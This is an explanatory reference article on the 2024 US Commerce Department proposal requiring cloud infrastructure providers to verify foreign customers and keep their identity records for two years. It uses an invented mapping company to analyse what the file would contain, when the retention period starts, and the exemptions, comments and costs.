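# How long cloud providers would keep customer identity files under the 2024 US know-your-customer proposal

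## Why Commerce proposed identity files for cloud customers

Know-your-customer rules require a business to find out who its customers are and keep a record. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing infrastructure over the internet. These companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep the records for at least two years after an account closes or anyone last accesses it. The proposal came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers US export controls. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the text of the proposal, begins by describing the problem BIS wanted to solve, which is that foreign hackers rent American servers to steal data, spy and threaten critical infrastructure,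 and can then move quickly to other rented servers.

### Renting a server and leaving it

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a customer rents processing, storage or networking and runs software of its choice on it, while the provider maintains the hardware. Often the provider divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, and each customer controls its share over the internet. A customer with heavier needs can rent a whole physical computer, called a "bare-metal" server. Customers usually sign up through an online form, and they can have a server running within minutes and delete it just as quickly.

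BIS's broad category would include free trials, proxy services, domain name lookup services, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website on servers close to its readers. It would exclude domain name registration because the registrar supplies no computing resource.

A cloud provider can serve customers while knowing very little about them. Commenters told Commerce that the industry collects no uniform set of data before opening an account, though providers normally require an email address and a method of payment. Anyone can create an email address under any name, and a working card number doesn't prove who is using it. Commerce believed that many providers already collected more, but no general rule required them to.

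Intruders take advantage of the speed as well as the anonymity. In an advance notice of September 2021 under the same title, the Department of Commerce (2021) described how foreign actors usually obtain accounts, directly or from a reseller, use them against American targets, destroy the evidence and move to another service. Investigators often start after the intruder has moved on, with a victim's logs and an internet address that leads to a provider. If the intruder has already wiped and deleted the server, the provider's own account record may be the only one left to request. The intruder cannot delete that record, but the provider could delete it or may never have made a useful one. An identity file, the set of identity records a provider would have to keep on a customer, would fill that gap.

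Resale makes customers harder to identify. A foreign company that resells American servers may not track who its own customers are, so a legal demand served on the American provider may yield only the reseller's name. BIS therefore says in section 7.300(a) of the proposed text that the purpose is to facilitate law enforcement requests for the records. Elsewhere in the proposal, Commerce also mentions using them to identify victims and help them defend their networks. How long the provider keeps the file matters mainly to prosecutors, who may want the name years later, since a warning to a victim is most useful within days.

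### Executive Order 13984 and the advance notice

President Donald Trump signed the order behind the proposal, *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021), on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents wide powers over dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. The emergency dates from April 2015 and concerns cyberattacks from abroad. Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Providers would also have to keep records of the person's identity, means of payment, email address, telephone number, and the internet addresses used to access the account.

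Trump's order required the rules to restrict other parties' access to the records and avoid an undue burden on providers. It also let the Secretary exempt a provider that followed good security practice. A separate part of the order allowed the Secretary to take "special measures", which could restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in a country with many resellers or users involved in cyberattacks.

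In the order, Trump required providers to keep the records securely but did not specify for how long. Commerce therefore chose the two-year period itself and could change it without a new order from the president.

Commerce missed the deadline of 18 July 2021. According to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules, the White House office that reviews regulations received a draft on 5 August and cleared it on 13 September. Commerce published it on 24 September, but only as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule. The public had until 25 October to answer.

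The Department of Commerce asked, among other things, whether providers could verify foreigners without in practice checking everyone, and whether they knew who the real users were when customers bought through a reseller. It raised retention in a question about privacy law in the European Union and California, asking whether to consider "specific limitations on the amount of time that such records must be kept". Such limitations would restrict how long providers had to keep records. The minimum retention period that the department proposed in 2024 also does this, but it does not by itself stop a provider from keeping a file longer.

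Commerce received 21 comments. According to its later summary, many commenters supported record-keeping duties across a broad range of services, but the summary doesn't mention any suggested number of years for keeping the records. Most commenters wanted the department to weigh costs against benefits and feared that the costs would be substantial. Some asked for a risk-based approach, in which each provider fits its checks to its own products and customers, and BIS largely adopted this. Many also urged the department to help police get data from domain-name registries and registrars, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had made that data harder to obtain.

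A few commenters doubted that the proposal would work, because capable intruders know how to get past identity checks. This objection also applies to retention, since keeping false details longer does not make them more accurate. But a file with a false name may also contain a payment trail that investigators can follow or an internet address that reappears in another account, and they may notice such a link only after several attacks.

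### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed rule

President Joe Biden left Trump's order in place. In its plan for carrying out the national cybersecurity strategy, the White House assigned Commerce to publish a proposed rule, and White House reviewers received a draft on 16 August 2023. They were still reviewing it when Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023.

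Biden's order added two duties for US providers. They would have to report to Commerce when a foreign person uses their machines to train a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks, and make sure that foreign resellers verify the identity of their own customers. Commerce combined these duties with the older ones in one proposal. The reviewers cleared it on 19 January 2024, and it appeared in the Federal Register ten days later, about two and a half years after Trump's deadline. Comments were due on 29 April 2024.

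### Providers, customers and beneficial owners

Whether an identity file exists would depend on how Commerce's proposal defines a few terms. A US provider is any US person that offers IaaS, including American resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States.

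The customer is the individual or entity that holds an account, which Trump defined as a formal business relationship for supplying IaaS with a record of the transactions. A foreign customer is one that is not a US person. Anyone present in the country counts as a US person, so a Brazilian student who rents a server would be a foreign customer while in São Paulo but not while in a dormitory in Ohio.

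Many customers are companies, and a company's name may reveal little about who owns or controls it. BIS therefore proposed that providers also identify each beneficial owner, meaning an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If five partners each owned a fifth of a company, none would meet the ownership threshold, so a partner would count as a beneficial owner only by exercising substantial control. BIS asked the public how to define "substantial control".

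The customer identification program is a provider's written procedure for collecting, verifying, storing and protecting this information. Each provider would write its own, subject to common minimum requirements, and would have to show the Commerce Department a written description of it.

A provider would collect basic data from every prospective customer, because it could not otherwise tell who is foreign, but it would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that accurate verification would likely force providers to collect and retain information on every customer, including Americans. BIS had itself said that providers would need to collect data from every customer. Retention was less settled, as BIS had asked whether it should require secure deletion of the data for accounts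 that only US persons open, own and can access.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) went further and asked the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984. It argued that know-your-customer requirements are costly, especially for small businesses, and do little to reduce abuse of rented servers at scale. The Chamber speaks for businesses that would bear the cost, but this is a serious argument against using identity checks to prevent abuse. It has less force against the purpose in section 7.300(a), because records that deter nobody can still help investigators after an attack.

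### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

Trump revoked one of the two presidential orders, Executive Order 14110, through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, and the White House (2025) recorded the revocation in a notice that March. This removed the specific basis for the reports on AI training and for the express instruction on foreign resellers. The central requirement, that US providers verify their foreign customers and keep records on them, rests on the older order.

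As far as official documents show, Executive Order 13984 is still in force. The national emergency it is based on lapses unless the president renews it each year, and Trump renewed it on 24 March 2026 in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). In a message to Congress that day, Trump (2026) listed the orders related to the emergency and marked Executive Order 14110 as revoked, but not Executive Order 13984.

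There appears to be no official statement that Commerce has finalised or withdrawn the proposed rule. It was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, an online database of AI policy documents. In the fall of 2023, the rule had an entry in the Unified Agenda, a regular publication that lists the rules federal agencies are working on. No entry under its identifier, RIN 0694-AJ35, has been found in the 2026 edition, which covers the twelve months to the end of October 2026.

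Two documents that accompany or summarise that edition support the same conclusion but don't settle it. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, BIS lists only the three planned actions it considers most important, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, so the omission of the cloud rule proves little. A longer summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists Commerce's short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules, and the cloud rule isn't among them. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, but it includes closely related ones, such as a planned rule on risky transactions involving data centers, so this omission is slightly stronger evidence.

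Commerce has most likely left the proposal open and stopped working on it. Trump's Executive Order 13984 doesn't force the department to finish the rules, because it set a deadline only for proposing them. The November 2026 export rule for overseas data centers is a separate measure. If Commerce did publish a final rule, providers would probably have up to a year to comply, as the department anticipated in 2024.

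## What the file on a foreign customer would contain

Suppose Maravel Charts, an invented mapping company, opens an account directly with a US provider to process seabed measurements. Maravel is an Estonian company with its office in Lisbon. Ana Reis, who is Portuguese, owns 45 percent of it, Tomas Kask, an Estonian, owns 30 percent, and Grace Hill, an American citizen who lives in Lisbon, owns the other 25 percent. Rui Leal, the managing director, runs the business but owns no shares.

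The minimum contents of Maravel's identity file would come from two lists in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Section 7.302(d)(1)(iii) lists the information that a provider would have to obtain from a foreign customer. Section 7.302(e)(1) would make the provider keep all of it, along with records of how it checked the customer's identity. Maravel's entries might look like this:

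| Item | Entry for Maravel | When it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Maravel Charts, and the name it traded under until 2022 | If the company takes a new name |
| Address | The Lisbon office | If the company moves |
| Places of use | Lisbon and a survey ship | Whenever staff work elsewhere |
| Jurisdiction of organisation | Estonia | Rarely |
| Beneficial owners | Reis, Kask, Hill and probably Leal | When shares or control change hands |
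| Means and source of payment | The number of a company credit card | With a new card or payment method |
| Email and telephone | The office's contact details | Occasionally |
| IP addresses, with date and time | The internet addresses from which staff sign in | Possibly at every sign-in |
| Documents relied on | A copy or description of a company register extract and the owners' passports | When the provider checks again |
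| Other verification | A small test charge to the card, and its result | When the provider checks again |
| Discrepancies resolved | The register shows an old address in Tallinn, and a lease confirms the move to Lisbon | When a new mismatch appears |

### Names, owners and payment

Providers today would have only part of this information. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), or i2Coalition, told Commerce that providers rarely if ever ask who owns a customer, so ownership would be the newest part of the file. It would also be among the hardest parts to check, because companies often treat their ownership as a commercial secret.

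All three of Maravel's shareholders reach the 25 percent threshold. A beneficial owner is always an individual, so if Kask held his shares through another company, the provider would still need his name. Leal has no shares but runs the business, so a cautious provider would include him as someone who exercises substantial control.

BIS wanted providers to collect the same identifying information for foreign beneficial owners as for the customer itself. A provider could easily record Reis's street address. But Reis may never pay a bill or sign in to the account, and BIS did not explain what the provider should enter for payment details and IP addresses in that case.

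Hill is American, so the file would name her as an owner but would not need the full list, which applies only to foreign owners. The provider would still have to establish that she is American, and it would probably have to record whatever she supplied to prove it, since section 7.302(e) covers all information obtained during identification.

BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, objected to the requirement to record places of use. It argued that BIS should drop the requirement because one customer may use a service from dozens of places at once. The objection seems right. At sign-up, Maravel could only predict where its staff would work, whereas the internet addresses in the file would show where they appeared to connect from. Those addresses can mislead too, because a customer can route its connection through a machine in another country.

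The provider would record whichever payment identifiers apply, such as a card number, account number, transaction number or virtual currency wallet address. Trump's order had also mentioned the financial institution behind the payment. BIS did not list it separately, but a card number normally identifies the bank that issued it.

BIS also departed from the order by leaving out national identification numbers, which Trump had listed with names and addresses among the records to keep. Public feedback convinced BIS that verifying the numbers would be unduly burdensome and wasn't necessary to establish identity. The minimum list has no date of birth either, so an investigator might have only an address and contact details to distinguish people with the same name. The identification number and date of birth may still end up in the file, since a copy of a passport usually shows both.

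### Records of the identity check

The provider would have to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who Maravel is. BIS would let it use documents, other methods or both, and choose which documents to accept. The provider's written program would have to name those documents and explain how staff decide whether they are valid.

The provider could keep either a copy or a description of each document it relied on. Two years later, an investigator with a copy of Kask's passport could compare the photograph with other evidence or notice a forgery. A note that an employee saw an Estonian passport in May would show little else. The preamble, BIS's explanation of the proposal, mentions only descriptions, but the regulatory text clearly allows both.

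Many providers would probably keep copies of identity documents. In its comment on the proposal, *NPRM on Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, predicted this for people who claim to be American. It reasoned that providers would want proof of their checks in case of an audit, and the same reasoning applies to foreign customers. But passport scans are expensive to protect, and a provider that fears a break-in might prefer to keep descriptions of the documents.

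If the provider used other methods to verify identity, it would have to describe them and record the results. BIS did not specify any, though it asked whether to require email or payment verification for everyone. If the usual methods failed to verify a company, or left the provider in doubt, the provider would have to seek more information about the people behind the account, including those who signed for it.

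The file would also record how the provider resolved any "substantive discrepancy". For Maravel, that is an outdated address. This entry could be more useful than the name in an intruder's file, because it would show which details did not match and how the applicant explained the mismatch.

A file could contain much less if the customer used the account before verification was complete. Section 7.302(d)(2) would have providers verify customers before opening an account, but section 7.302(d)(3) would let them set terms for using an account while verification continues. BIS asked whether to allow this early access, and BSA urged it to, because customers who have to wait may go to a foreign competitor. An intruder with early access could rent a server for three days and leave before the check finished. The file would then contain the intruder's own unverified answers, plus the payment details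 and sign-in addresses.

The small amount of work that BIS expected also suggests fairly thin verification records. The agency estimated that collecting and checking one customer's information would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared this with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The comparison is not entirely fair, since banks look into much more than identity, but 20 minutes is still very little time to read an Estonian register extract, identify four people and ask about an old address.

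### What the sign-in log would cover

Most of Maravel's file would be complete when the account opened. After that, Maravel would have to tell the provider when it added a beneficial owner, and the provider would periodically check that the file was still accurate. BIS did not say whether a new card number should replace the old one in the file or appear beside it. The requirement to keep "all identifying information" obtained suggests both should stay, and an investigator would want the card Maravel was using at the time of an attack.

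The log of internet protocol (IP) addresses could grow much faster. An IP address identifies a connection to the internet, and with the date and time it can often lead to a particular office or household. The provider would have to collect the addresses used "for access or administration" of the account and the time of each action. The proposal lists this item among the information to collect before an account opens, when the only connection to record is the one used to apply, so the requirement makes sense only if the provider keeps collecting addresses afterwards.

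How many sign-in records a provider must collect depends on the phrase "related to ongoing verification" of the foreign person's ownership or control of the account. Trump used nearly the same phrase in 2021, and BIS added only the reference to control. The phrase may explain the purpose of the log, in which case the provider records every sign-in because any of them may show that someone else has taken over the account. It could also limit the log to the sign-ins a provider uses for its periodic checks. A provider that checked Maravel four times a year might then keep four entries instead of several thousand.

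The wider reading fits the text better. BIS wrote of "each such access or administrative action", and its summary in the preamble lists the IP addresses without mentioning verification. A log of four sign-ins would also be of little use in answering the law enforcement requests that the proposal is meant to help with. The Center for Democracy & Technology read the requirement this way and listed the date and time of each access among the data providers would keep. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition counted IP addresses among the information that providers would have to keep updating and verifying. It thought doing this in full was practically impossible.

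But the narrower reading gives the phrase some effect, and lawyers generally assume that drafters include words for a reason. A provider that wanted to store less would have a reasonable argument, though BIS could remove that argument by deleting the phrase.

The meaning of "access" is also unclear. Maravel's staff might sign in to the provider's website to start a server and then connect directly to the server to work on it. BIS defined an account as a business relationship but did not define access, so it is uncertain whether the direct connections belong in the log. If they do not, an intruder who signed in once and then worked only on the server would leave only one entry.

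### Why American accounts would have no file

If Maravel were an American company and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the requirements would not apply to its account, but a single foreign beneficial owner would bring the account under the rule. BIS limited the requirements this way because Trump's order calls for checks on foreign persons only.

The preamble and the regulatory text differ on how much information Americans would have to give before a provider could rule them out as foreign customers. In the preamble, BIS described collecting all the basic details, from name to IP addresses, from every existing and prospective customer the program covers. In the text, the minimum list applies only to potential foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and the provider would decide what it needs from everyone else to tell whether they are US persons. An American student renting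 a small server might therefore have to give all these details under the preamble but perhaps far fewer under the text. If Commerce finalised both as they stand, only the text would be binding.

The preamble and the proposed rule text also differ on verification. According to the preamble, providers would not have to verify customers whose accounts a US person opens. But section 7.302(d)(2)(iv) exempts an account from the other requirements only if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. Another paragraph calls for reasonable due diligence on anyone who claims to be one. A provider would be unwise to rely on the preamble, because each violation could carry a civil penalty of $250,000 or more.

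Proving that a customer is a US person can be difficult. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that a driver's licence is not enough, because foreign visitors can get one, which leaves mainly passports and green cards. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, since BIS's definition of a US person also includes anyone located in the United States. Proving location is a separate problem, because a passport doesn't show where its holder is today.

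The text is less clear about accounts opened before a rule takes effect. Its minimum list refers to "potential" customers and to information obtained before opening, so a literal reader might conclude that a provider needed no file on Maravel if it had been a customer since 2020. BIS probably did not intend this, since the preamble includes existing customers and providers would have to report to Commerce how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified and when each account began.

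### Access to the file

Under section 7.302(e)(3), a provider's program would have to include methods to keep the records from third parties. Those methods should also keep out employees who do not need them for their work. BIS mentioned encryption as one of several ways to protect the records, so a provider could meet the requirement without it. The limits would not apply to sharing threat information with other US providers or industry groups.

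The proposed rule's exception for lawful third-party access is wider than the one in Trump's order, which allowed access only if it was both consistent with the order and permitted by law. BIS would allow access that is consistent with the rule "or lawful". Taken literally, this would let a provider share Maravel's file with a business partner whenever no other law forbade it. BIS may have worded the sentence carelessly, since the preamble repeats the order's stricter version.

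Under the proposal, police would still normally need at least a subpoena to get Maravel's name, address and payment details from the file. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally bars cloud companies from giving customer records to government agencies without legal process, except in cases such as emergencies or customer consent.

The sign-in log may be harder for police to get. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought that IP records might require a court order rather than a subpoena. BSA grouped them with the basic subscriber information that police can get with a subpoena, which includes session times and temporarily assigned network addresses. Either way, the proposal would ensure that the records exist but wouldn't change what police need to obtain them.

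### Providers that would not need a file

To qualify for an exemption from the whole requirement under section 7.306, a provider would have to run an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", which focuses on how customers behave rather than who they are. The provider would list warning signs, such as a suspicious identity document, unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim. It would watch for these and respond, for instance by suspending an account or notifying the police. A senior manager or the board would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to update it as attackers changed their methods.

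A provider seeking an exemption would describe its program to the Secretary of Commerce, who would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding whether to grant it. The Secretary would consider whether the program suited the provider's size, how well it detected and responded to warning signs, and whether the provider supervised its resellers. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider voluntarily helped with police investigations and whether it belonged to a consortium that shares data on abuse while protecting privacy. An exempt provider would report to the Commerce Department every year, and the Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

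If Maravel's provider obtained this exemption, the identification program in section 7.302, the list of records and the two-year period would no longer apply. The provider would still have billing data but could decide how long to keep it. BIS asked whether good practice should include keeping event logs but did not make this a condition of the exemption. It also did not require exempt providers to keep identity records for any fixed time.

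Industry supported the principle, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others in asking the Commerce Department to put more emphasis on deterrence programs. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* also includes the idea of a consortium. In it, the Institute for Security and Technology reports that it has been studying how such programs could work with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a security group.

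The proposal sets no deadline for deciding on an exemption application and no procedure for appeals. BSA asked for both, and for providers to be exempt while their applications are pending. It would have preferred to let providers qualify by meeting published standards, without applying. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that a provider cannot look out for suspicious identity documents unless it collects identity documents, which would defeat much of the purpose of the exemption. This objection is slightly overstated, because BIS gave such documents only as an example of a warning sign for providers to consider.

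A provider that detects an attack and shuts down the server within an hour may protect victims better than one that has four passports on file. The same coalition cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which found that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign actors. But a prosecutor can't get a customer's name from a program that only detects abuse. Large providers already have security teams and could probably qualify for the exemption most easily, so the file requirement might not apply to a large share of rented servers.

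### Reports on AI training

Some of the same identity data would go to Commerce in reports on foreign training of large AI models. If Maravel trained a model that section 7.308 covers, its provider would have to report the training within 15 days of learning of it. The report would repeat Maravel's names, address, owners, payment details, email, telephone number and sign-in addresses. It would also include the expected dates of the training run, an estimate of the computation, and information on how Maravel protects the finished model from theft.

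Exempt providers would still have to file these reports, because section 7.306 expressly leaves section 7.308 in force. A provider with an approved deterrence program would therefore need identity data on the few customers who train such models, even though it kept no files on its other customers. Section 7.308 does not specify how long the provider must keep its copy of a report.

These reports raise a legal problem that the identity file does not. Both BSA and the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that routinely sending customer data to Commerce without a subpoena or court order would violate the Stored Communications Act. The center said its objection under the Act did not extend to keeping the records. The argument is strong because an agency cannot override a statute by regulation, but it has become less urgent since Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

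### What the file would leave out

Neither list covers what Maravel does with its servers, so the file would not contain its seabed data, the programs it runs or the messages it sends. Providers often could not supply this information anyway. According to BSA, many restrict their own access to customers' data, and contracts often forbid them to look at it except in narrow circumstances. Even the AI training reports would depend largely on what customers chose to tell their providers.

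BIS's minimum list also leaves out records of which customer was using each server's IP address at a given time, a less obvious omission that could cause more trouble. When someone attacks a hospital from a rented server, the hospital's logs show the server's address, but the identity file would contain the addresses from which the customer signed in. Cloud companies constantly reassign server addresses, so the provider would need the assignment records to get from the hospital's log to Maravel's file. Providers have their own reasons to keep these records, but one that deleted them after six months could keep Maravel's complete file for two years but still be unable to tell an investigator that Maravel was using the server.

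## When the two years would start and end

In section 7.302(e)(2), BIS would require a provider to keep Maravel's file for at least two years from "the date the Account is closed or the date the Account was last accessed". Those dates can be far apart, and BIS did not state which one applies.

Suppose the rule is in force and Maravel has finished its seabed project. An employee signs in for the last time on 10 June 2026, but the company forgets to close the account until 31 January 2028. If the two years start at last access, the provider may delete the file after 10 June 2028, little more than four months after the account closed. If they start at closure, the provider must keep the file until 31 January 2030. If an investigator traced an old attack to the account in March 2029, the provider would still have the complete file if the period ran from closure, but might already have deleted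 it if the period ran from last access.

### Last access or closure

Read literally, the word "or" seems to let the provider choose either date. A provider that deletes Maravel's file in the summer of 2028 has kept it for two years after one of them. The preamble doesn't clarify this, since it only reverses the order to "last accessed or closed". Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's summary for clients, also gives the two dates as alternatives.

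Customers can't normally use an account after it closes, so last access almost always comes first. If the earlier date were enough, as the literal reading implies, BIS would have had no reason to mention closure. But if only closure counted, it would have had no reason to mention last access. Both dates have a purpose if closure counts for accounts that someone closes and last access counts for accounts that customers abandon.

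This is probably what BIS meant, and it would require the provider to keep Maravel's file until January 2030. But if Maravel had waited until July 2028 to cancel, the provider could have deleted the file that June, because nobody had used the account for two years, even though it was still open. Closing the account would then have started a two-year retention period after the file was gone.

A cautious provider would wait for the later date, which satisfies every reading of the rule. A provider that wanted to hold less personal data could reasonably argue for deleting sooner, and US courts are reluctant to uphold a penalty when a rule did not give fair warning. BIS could remove the ambiguity for closed accounts by adding "whichever is later".

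### Accounts that stay open

Those three words would not settle when the two years start for an account that never closes. Maravel, for example, might set up a server in June 2026 to collect readings from buoys and never sign in again, while the server keeps running and the provider keeps charging the company's card. If last access means the last sign-in, the provider could delete Maravel's identity file in June 2028, even though Maravel was still a customer. An intruder's file could likewise be deleted while their server was still receiving stolen data, provided that the payments went through.

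How long a provider would have to keep the file depends largely on what counts as access, which BIS did not define. If every connection to a server counted, a stranger who opened a map on Maravel's website would make the provider keep Maravel's identity file longer. BIS probably had the customer's own use in mind, because the sign-in log is meant to help show who controls the account. But customers often give a program a stored key and let it start and stop servers every night. A provider could reasonably count this as access or not, because the program acts for the customer but no person signs in.

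The periodic accuracy checks make it harder to justify deleting a current customer's file, because a provider cannot check details it has deleted. This is a stronger reason to keep the customer's current name and address than to keep older records. A provider might keep the name and address for its checks and argue that it could delete the passport copies and the sign-in records from 2026.

Counting only from closure would avoid the problem, but the two years might never begin. The rule would cover free trials, which people often abandon without closing their accounts. A provider would have to keep these customers' files indefinitely unless it closed the accounts itself, so how long it kept them would depend on its policy on inactive accounts. A provider that closed accounts after one year without use would keep each file for three years after the last sign-in, while one that waited five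 years would keep it for seven.

The proposal also doesn't define closure. BIS lists closing an account and suspending it as separate responses to suspicious activity, so a suspended account is presumably still open. Providers may well suspend an intruder's account as soon as they notice an attack and leave it suspended. That account would have no closure date, so the provider would have to use the date of last access.

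BIS asked whether providers should have procedures for an account that a foreign person uses again after more than two years of inactivity, and whether they should ask that person for identifying information again. That threshold matches the retention period, which suggests that BIS expected some providers to have deleted the file by then, even though the account was still open. This is the best evidence that the two-year retention period can start at last access without the account being closed. It isn't conclusive, since BIS may only have worried that the old details would be out of date.

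The proposed text doesn't say what happens if a customer returns after the provider has deleted its file. If Maravel signed in again in September 2028, the two years would restart, but there might be little left to retain. The provider would have to collect the basic details before opening an account, but Maravel's account would already be open. The periodic check might eventually lead the provider to collect the details again, though BIS set no interval for it.

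Asking again would be sensible even if the provider still had the old file. Criminals steal and sell credentials for forgotten accounts, so the person who returns may have nothing to do with Maravel, and investigators relying on the old file would pursue Reis and Kask instead. BIS limited its question to foreign persons, but a provider often couldn't tell whether the person using the account was foreign without asking who they were.

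### Applicants the provider refuses

A rejected applicant never has an account, so there is no closure or last access from which to count the two years. BIS's list of required records also covers foreign customers and owners "buying from" a provider, and BIS defined a customer as someone who contracts for an account. On that wording, a provider that spotted a forged passport could delete its copy the next day.

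BIS may have wanted providers to keep more than this. Section 7.302(e) begins with a general duty to keep a record of all information obtained during identification, which would include information from applicants. In the preamble, BIS also described a record of the evidence a customer provided when first attempting to open an account. Providers would have to record how they resolved each failed verification, and tell Commerce how they would stop foreign persons who failed verification from opening new accounts. That would be hard to do without a record of who those people were, but BIS set no period for keeping one.

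These records could help investigators. An intruder may apply to several providers before one accepts, and the failed applications may contain the same photograph under different names or a card that later paid for a server elsewhere. The gap is smaller where a provider lets people use an account while it checks their identity, because the provider would then have to keep the file for two years after closing the account.

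### One period for the whole file

The two years depend on what happens to the account, so every record in the file has the same earliest deletion date, regardless of age. If Maravel were a customer from 2027 to 2037, the provider would have to keep the whole file until 2039, including the documents from 2027 and the numbers of expired cards. If Maravel's staff signed in 20 times each working day and the provider logged every sign-in, the log would have about 50,000 entries.

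People who have left the company would stay in the file too. If Kask sold his shares in 2028, the provider would still have his address and passport details eleven years later. If a customer opened an account on Monday and closed it on Thursday, as an intruder might, the provider could delete those few days of records two years after the closure. Providers would therefore store far more personal data about long-standing customers, most of them ordinary businesses, than about the short-lived accounts that often interest investigators most.

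US banks have two retention periods. Under the current text of 31 CFR 1020.220 (eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*), a bank must keep identifying information such as a name and address for five years after an account closes, but records of how it verified that information for only five years after making them. If Maravel opened a bank account on 1 March 2026, gave the bank its company register extract that day and closed the account on 31 January 2028, the bank could delete its description of the extract after 1 March 2031 but would have to keep the company's address until 31 January 2033. For credit card accounts, the period for identifying information can also start when the account becomes dormant. The Treasury and the banking regulators reported in *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003) that commenters had objected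 to keeping verification records for five years after closure, so the shorter period was probably a concession. BIS copied much of the bank rule's list of records but not its separate periods, and gave no reason.

The two years are a minimum, and BIS's text would not require a provider to delete Maravel's file when they end. BIS did not propose the upper limit that the Department of Commerce had asked about in 2021. In reply to comments about privacy law, BIS wrote that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with international obligations, either because the information is not protected or because an exemption applies. It didn't say which reason applies to which records. The first reason looks doubtful for an individual's name, address and passport, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats as personal data.

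The regulation generally forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it. After the two years, a provider would probably need another reason to keep a copy of Reis's passport. Because the starting date is unclear, the provider could delete the file too early and risk an American penalty, or keep it too long and risk a complaint in Europe.

### Why two years

BIS preliminarily determined that providers needed to keep the information for two years so that law enforcement could obtain it if it suspected an account of hosting malicious activity. This is a reason for keeping records, but it doesn't explain why the period should be two years instead of one or five. BIS cited no figures on how long investigations take. Its formal analysis of alternatives compares the proposal with issuing no rule and with exempting small companies, but not with a different retention period.

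BIS asked the public how burdensome two years would be, and whether there were other ways to provide "both immediate and long-term access" to customer information. One possibility would be to keep most files briefly and those of suspicious accounts for longer. Under the proposed clause, a provider that shut down an account for attacking a hospital would have to keep that customer's file for two years, just as it would Maravel's. But often nobody suspects an account until long after the customer has gone, and by then a provider following the more selective rule would have deleted the file along with the harmless ones.

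BSA asked BIS to cut the required period to at most 90 days. It argued that a large store of identity data attracts thieves, and cited security guidance in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, itself part of the Commerce Department, advises organisations to keep information only as long as they need it. BSA also warned that a two-year requirement could cause friction with allies that put more weight on limiting data and make it harder to keep information flowing between the United States and the EU.

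The security concern is serious, but the guidance does not imply a 90-day period. If investigators need a customer's name after 18 months, keeping it that long is necessary in the guidance's sense. BSA offered no more evidence for 90 days than BIS did for two years. Whether two years would be enough depends on how late investigators ask, and the intrusion cases later in this reference are better evidence of that than either document.

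A shorter period would also make the unclear starting date more important. If the 90 days ran from closure, the provider would have to keep Maravel's file until 30 April 2028. If they ran from last access, they would end on 8 September 2026, more than 16 months before the account closed. Many legitimate customers leave an account unused for three months, so under that second reading providers could delete the files for many accounts that are still open. BSA did not ask BIS to clarify which date applies.

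No public comment appears to ask for more than two years, although many commenters in 2021 supported record-keeping in general. The public comments may overrepresent companies that would bear the cost, because those companies have good reason to write in, while federal investigators can give Commerce their views privately. BIS has not answered BSA's request and would normally do so only in a final rule.

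### The cost of keeping the records

BIS's estimate of the cost is little help in choosing between 90 days, two years and the five years that apply to banks. It calculated the yearly cost of running identification programs as follows:

| Step in the estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Companies running a program | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts per company each year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Staff cost per account | $39 | $39 |
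| Yearly cost per company | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Yearly cost for the industry | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |

The $39 pays for about a third of an hour of an operations manager's time at $118 an hour, which is the average wage doubled to include benefits and overheads. For the low estimate, BIS started with 25 core providers and assumed that a fifth of them already had what they needed. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although it thought most of them do not resell cloud infrastructure. The high total is more than 900 times the low one only because it assumes more companies and accounts.

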